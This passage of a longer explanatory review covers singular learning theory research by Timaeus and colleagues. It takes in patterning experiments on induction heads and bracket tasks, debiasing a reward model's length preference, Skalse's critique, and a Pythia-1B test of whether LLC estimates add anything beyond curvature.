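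Consistent measurements may still be inaccurate. Timaeus also wrote that validating the science did not yet establish that its techniques would scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that the resulting understanding would improve safety. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months.

### From reading to steering

In his 2025 talk, Hoogland described a longer-term hope called patterning. Materials scientists can sometimes start with the properties they want and work back to a recipe. He wanted to do the same for neural networks, working back from the desired properties to the training data. Wang and Murfet produced a first version of this in *Patterning* (2026).

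The matrix χ contains the susceptibilities, which are the model's responses to small changes in the data. It has a row for each thing measured and a column for each training example. If d*h* is a small change in the mix of data, the measurements change by d*μ* = χ d*h*. To steer the model, you choose the d*μ* you want and solve for d*h*. Many changes to the data might work, and the pseudo-inverse of χ, written χ†, gives the smallest: d*h* = χ† d*μ*.

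Their first target was the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. The calculation picked out tokens that continue a repeated phrase, and Wang and Murfet retrained the model with those tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times the usual amount, using four models for each setting. At zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At two and four, they formed earlier and became stronger. Normal models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at the highest setting often had three. A model is expected to fail to learn a pattern when its training ignores the best examples, so the experiment mainly shows that susceptibilities can find those examples.

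The second experiment was a harder test, in which small transformers had to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting. When two solutions have the same loss, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC, so Wang and Murfet tried to raise the LLC of the solution they didn't want.

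They used susceptibilities to identify two kinds of sequence that should do this, generated more of each, and trained 100 new models on each modified dataset. Both rules gave the same answer on all the added sequences, so the new data gave no direct evidence for either rule. They then tested the models on the sequences missing from training, where models score close to 1 if they check nesting and close to 0 if they count.

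| Training data | Intended effect | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" data, all 100 models learned to count, and the LLC of the nesting solution rose as planned. The "almost equal" data also shifted models in the intended direction, toward nesting, but less strongly. It was meant to make counting more complex, but instead it lowered the LLC of both solutions, nesting's more than counting's. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes were too large for a theory that assumes tiny ones.

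### Debiasing a reward model

The first practical use of patterning came in September 2026, after Timaeus's leaders had moved to Resolution. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model, which scores possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers. This one had 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 74,500 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

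The RM-Bench benchmark measures the bias. In its Easy questions, the correct answer is longer or more formatted. In its Normal questions, the answers match in style, and in its Hard questions, the wrong answer has the fancier style. Wang and colleagues measured how each training pair affected the loss on each group of questions. They then weighted the pairs in a way that should raise the loss on Easy questions and lower it on Hard ones, and retrained the model with those weights.

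| Questions | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model was much less biased. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which means the model was no better at judging content. Accuracy on Hard questions rose unevenly, by 36 points for chat but only 0.3 for code.

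As a side effect, accuracy fell by 44 points on the Easy safety questions that test whether a model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs that ranked a long answer above a short refusal. The calculation had given these pairs very little weight, apparently in part because the better answer was longer. Restoring their normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and kept the gain on Hard questions. A more detailed target, with separate measurements for each subject, mostly avoided the problem, but it gained only 10.2 points on Hard questions and lost 4.3 points on a second benchmark, where the simpler target lost 1.4.

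The weights also worked on related models without repeating the measurements, which had taken about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family and by 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 in a model from a different family. A rival method, SteerRM, needs no retraining and has raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points, though in a different reward model.

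The study is good evidence that susceptibilities can identify useful changes to real training data. Weighting the pairs by length alone gave far worse results, so the method does more than penalise long answers. But Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they had consulted the second benchmark when choosing their settings. The changes were again much larger than the theory covers. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the better and worse answers. They say the method's success at this strength is an empirical finding, "not a consequence of the theory".

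In January, Wang and Murfet had distinguished patterning from ordinary data selection by its focus on internal structure. The reward-model study instead targeted losses on a benchmark, averaged over parameter settings near the trained model's. Targeting losses makes the method easier to use but gives less direct evidence that anyone can choose what forms inside a large network.

### Knobs, settings and automated research

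Even with perfect control over training, someone would still have to decide what to aim for. Resolution says in its launch post that SLT might provide the "knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, but not the settings, meaning how the model should behave. Similarly, in the reward-model study, the susceptibilities showed which pairs to reweight, but people had decided that a preference for long answers was a fault, and others had built a benchmark to measure it. Resolution hopes that scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, will help people choose the settings.

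The launch post also gives a newer reason to want theory. AI systems can now run experiments and do serious mathematics, so they could produce large amounts of alignment research, and the hard part will be telling real progress from apparent progress. Researchers with a theory can check both whether a result follows from the theory and whether it holds up in an experiment, and one check may catch a mistake that the other misses. The founders concede that their proofs will be about simplified models and so will still need experiments. They are also not confident that automated research will work in time.

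This argument would support any theory precise enough to make predictions that can fail, so it doesn't favour SLT in particular. The bracket experiment still shows how testing such predictions could help. If Wang and Murfet had looked only at the retrained models, both datasets would have counted as successes. But they had used the theory to predict which way the LLC should move, so they could see that one dataset had worked for the wrong reason.

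## What sceptics dispute and how Timaeus's side replies

Critics of SLT accept Watanabe's theorems. They question how much the theorems explain about networks trained by gradient descent, whether the usual sampler measures what the theory defines, and whether the work will make AI safer in time.

### A Bayesian theory and networks that aren't Bayesian

The best-developed critique is Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse, a safety researcher who had attended an SLT workshop in June 2023, argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, or do well on data they haven't seen.

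A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, recognises new digits well, although you would expect a polynomial with 500,000 coefficients, fitted to 50,000 points, to predict new points badly. Networks can often fit random labels too, so this one could have fitted its training images in many ways that fail on new ones. Training must somehow favour simple functions, and Skalse wants a theory that explains how.

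SLT seems to offer an answer. With enough data, a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low LLC, and a low LLC means a simple function. Skalse accepts the first claim and attacks the second with this polynomial:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only data point is (1, 1). Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it, and the constant is the more sensible guess. But the constant constrains five parameters, while x⁴ constrains only θ₁ and leaves many ways to set the other products to zero. Skalse concludes that x⁴ has the lower LLC, so the learner will be biased towards the worse guess.

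The example doesn't quite work. A product of parameters adds 1/2 to the LLC whether or not its correct value is zero, as in the network that multiplies by *a* and then *b*. With enough data to fix all five coefficients, every solution has an LLC of 5/2, and only the weaker logarithmic factor favours x⁴. The example is easily fixed by using f(x) = *a*x⁴ + *b*³ instead. If the true function is x⁴, *a* adds 1/2 and *b* adds 1/6, giving an LLC of 2/3. If it is the constant 1, each adds 1/2, giving an LLC of 1, so the more complicated function has the lower LLC.

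So Skalse is right in general that whether a low LLC means a simple function depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, and SLT's theorems apply to good and bad maps alike. He calls the theory's guarantee of good predictions "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it is only useful if the learner's built-in biases suit the real world. He argues that neural networks generalise because simple functions take up far more of their parameter space, so training is likely to land on one. If you accept that, he says, you don't need SLT to explain generalisation.

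In the comments, Murfet said he thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but conceded that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise so well on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also said he had met people who believed SLT had already explained why neural networks do so well, and he called Skalse's complaint about the messaging fair. He now saw the theory's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure.

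Patrick Forré, of the University of Amsterdam, replied that SLT does take the parameter map into account, because the LLC is calculated from it. He added that the theory does give a result about generalisation, which is that the average error of a Bayesian learner, beyond what is unavoidable, approaches λ/*n*. Another commenter tried to explain why a low LLC should correspond to simplicity. If a network with three neurons generates the data and you train one with four, the spare neuron can copy another or do nothing, which leaves many equally good settings and lowers the LLC. Skalse thought this assumed that the world resembles small networks, which was the very thing that needed explaining.

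Liam Carroll called the polynomial "quite pathological" and expected the LLC to track simplicity reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed that it probably does in neural networks and said his point was that the mathematics doesn't prove it.

Skalse won the argument about generalisation, but that weakens Timaeus's case less than it might seem to. Developmental interpretability depends on the LLC showing when a network's structure changes, and Skalse himself thought SLT might explain sudden changes in training, such as grokking.

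He also rejects the most common objection, that networks learn by gradient descent and not by Bayesian updating, because he thinks the two are similar enough in practice. Murfet is more worried about this objection. He told Filan (2024), in episode 31 of the AXRP podcast, that nobody had worked out how the two are related and that he did not expect a solution soon. He cited the toy model of superposition as a case where gradient descent seems to behave as the Bayesian theory predicts. That is a generous reading, since the predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon never appeared in ordinary training.

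Murfet's better reply is that the LLC is meaningful even without the Bayesian account, because it describes how the loss changes when you perturb the weights. If the LLC keeps changing when other methods show structure forming, he expects the missing proof to seem "a little bit academic". He wanted people to test this in more systems, and said three MATS scholars, Cindy Wu, Garrett Baker and Xinyu Qian, had recently been doing so.

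This defends the LLC as a measuring instrument, but patterning depends on a further assumption. Researchers choose data to make one solution more probable for a Bayesian learner, and assume that gradient descent will then favour that solution too. In a footnote, Wang and Murfet call this correspondence "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". As evidence for it, they cite a 2021 paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues, including Skalse.

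The theorems also assume unlimited data. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob objects that networks have so many dimensions that the approximation could be very far off with any realistic amount of data. Skalse has a related worry about smoothness. If the loss is the smaller of |*x*| and |*y*|, the perfect settings form a cross, and a random walker spends most of its time out along the arms. If the loss is smoothed, the centre becomes flatter and the walker gets stuck there, as SLT predicts. Many real networks have sharp corners like those in the unsmoothed loss. Murfet replies that only experiments can show whether the approximation holds. It worked in the toy model with a few hundred examples, but he called its usefulness for large language models an open question.

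### Does the sampler measure more than curvature?

Murfet was at first very pessimistic about estimating LLCs in large models because he doubted that anyone could sample accurately from such a complicated distribution. He came to think the LLC might depend on a robust signal that even a crude sampler picks up. The results on deep linear networks encouraged him, but he told Filan that those networks are less degenerate than real ones, and that "we have basically no idea" whether the values are right in language models. He trusted changes in the LLC more than its values.

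Sceptics also worry that the LLC estimate may only reproduce the curvature of the loss, a problem better sampling would not fix. If so, researchers could skip the sampler and use the Fisher information, which already gives the curvature near a trained model and which researchers used to judge which parameters matter long before Timaeus existed.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested both worries on Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model with 154 public checkpoints saved during training. The model had to close nested brackets of up to four types, as in "( [ ] )". By the end of training, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket about 60% of the time.

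They first found the mechanism without SLT, which gave them an independent answer to compare with the geometry. The model has 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 larger blocks called MLPs), and they identified a circuit of 26 by switching components off and tracing what passed between them. When they removed the part of the signal that records which brackets are open, accuracy fell from 61% to 15%. Removing random parts of the same size made almost no difference.

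Ji and colleagues then calculated each component's Fisher trace, its total curvature over all parameter directions, and compared it with the component's causal effect, meaning how much the predictions changed when they switched the component off. Changes in the two from one checkpoint to the next had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared, so it supports Timaeus less than it appears to. When they replaced each component's own effect with the median effect across the model, the correlation was still 0.50.

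They did much better with a simpler measurement, scaling each component's output up or down slightly and measuring how sharply the predictions responded. Changes in this response matched changes in causal effect at 0.97, and once they controlled for it, the Fisher trace added almost nothing. The match is expected, because scaling an output slightly is a milder form of switching it off, but it is still awkward for anyone who wants to find important components from geometry alone.

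At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues also estimated LLCs with a more careful sampler than SGLD. The estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as their causal effects, with a correlation of 0.64. This is the study's best support for Timaeus, since the circuit had been found by other means. However, the ranking also had a correlation of 0.997 with the ranking by Fisher trace, so the sampler added almost no information beyond curvature.

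The 0.64 correlation was also fragile. It fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, although there were only 177 places to test and the circuit had been identified on artificial strings. Disturbing every weight by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to its usual size, raised the correlations to 0.86 and 0.56. The LLC estimate clearly depends on that choice, even though the true LLC doesn't.

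They could also use the curvature to count how many directions the data constrain, which is closer to what the LLC is supposed to measure. The count kept rising as they raised the inverse temperature, because no gap separated constrained directions from free ones. Changes in the count correlated with changes in causal effect at 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. Circuit components mostly grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count. A researcher watching the count for signs of a new ability could have missed this circuit developing.

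SLT's distinctive claim is that flat places such as the *u*⁴ valley matter, and curvature misses them. Ji and colleagues found that the leading correction beyond curvature was typically about 0.03% of the estimate when the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. They did find these higher-order terms useful for studying pairs of components, where a related measure weakly tracked how the pair interacted (about 0.15, against 0.05 for control pairs).

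SGLD performed worst. With standard settings, it moved weights by three to seven times their typical size within 160 steps, and no run stayed in the region where the predictions held. At least 21 of the 24 setups gave a negative LLC. In a second set of runs, with a much lower inverse temperature, the full model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 expected from guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. Keeping the sampler close would take a pull of about γ = 700,000, far above the 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues suggest. At that strength, the loss landscape has almost no influence on where the sampler goes.

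Yet the SGLD estimates from that second set of settings tracked a change that the other measurements missed. During training, it became possible to read from the model's internal state how far back the last unclosed bracket was. The table compares how well several measurements tracked this change.

| Measurement | Correlation with the time trend removed | Correlation of changes between checkpoints |
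|---|---|---|
| SGLD estimate | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fisher information (model's own predictions) | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Fisher information (correct answers) | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Size of the gradient | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Effect of switching the component off | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Timaeus could fairly point to the first column. But the second shows that SGLD didn't identify when the change happened, and part of the 0.60 came from changes in the size of the weights. The estimate is also hard to interpret when the sampler has wrecked the model being measured.

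Timaeus reports consistent measurements from a few hundred draws, but these results suggest that a sampler can rank components consistently before it has settled. Ji and colleagues got nearly the same order of components (0.994) whether they averaged all the steps or only the last 60 draws. However, the values were nearly twice as large when they used only the last 60 draws, and in 90% of runs the loss was still rising at the end, so the runs were probably too short.

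The study tested one model on one artificial task, using plain SGLD. *From Global to Local* found that samplers with adaptive step sizes are more accurate, so Timaeus's current tools may do better. But its benchmark used deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, so it can't show whether those samplers stay close enough to the starting weights in a language model ten times larger. For now, anyone reporting an LLC from a large language model should also report how far the weights moved and the result from the Fisher information.

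### Safety, simpler tools and capabilities

Neel Nanda, who has run another interpretability stream at MATS, takes a pragmatic approach, starting from problems that researchers can make progress on with today's models and using whatever tool works. This isn't a criticism of SLT, but it implies that SLT would have to beat something simpler on a problem people care about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists pragmatic and developmental interpretability as two of six research orientations. It says it isn't clear that current methods for studying a model's internals can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

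Few direct comparisons exist. In the bracket task, simple scaling of outputs identified important components better than the geometry did, but only SGLD tracked the slow development of one internal variable. In the reward-model study, patterning beat weighting by length, but its gains can't be compared directly with SteerRM's because they come from different models. These results don't show that a safety team should choose an SLT method first.

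Timaeus has always argued that theory is needed for problems that today's tools might not reach. Murfet explained this to Filan using Nate Soares's argument that a model's capabilities may generalise further than its alignment. Some patterns in data, such as arithmetic, explain many things, and Murfet suspects that training embeds these more deeply in a model. Good behaviour added later by fine-tuning may be shallower. If so, it could break in unfamiliar conditions while the model's planning and reasoning survive. He hopes SLT can eventually measure which structures are deep and which are fragile before they break.

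A pragmatist who tests models only in familiar conditions could miss this, which is a reason to want theory. Murfet acknowledged that it was an optimistic story with little support so far, and he found it hard to say exactly how it would help. Progress since then has also been slower than Timaeus hoped in its review of 2024, because patterning was first put to practical use only in September 2026, and not on a frontier model.

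The last worry is that the work could do harm even if it succeeds, because a good theory of how networks learn would also help people build more powerful ones. When Filan put this to him, Murfet said he had discussed it at length with colleagues and remained very uncertain. In his view, a little extra theory hardly matters if simple scaling is enough to reach dangerous systems, but if progress stalls for lack of a better understanding of learning, SLT could supply it and make things worse.

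He leaned towards going ahead. He said capabilities had needed "essentially no theory" so far, whereas alignment might be stuck without it. He thought it would be embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a few people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it. Timaeus tried to favour directions that would help alignment more than capabilities, though he admitted having no systematic way to judge this. He would reconsider if capabilities progress stalled and theory looked likely to restart it.

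That answer predates patterning, a method that makes the worry more concrete. Wang and Murfet used patterning to make induction heads form earlier, and a developer could use it to teach a model other useful skills faster, without waiting for progress to stall.
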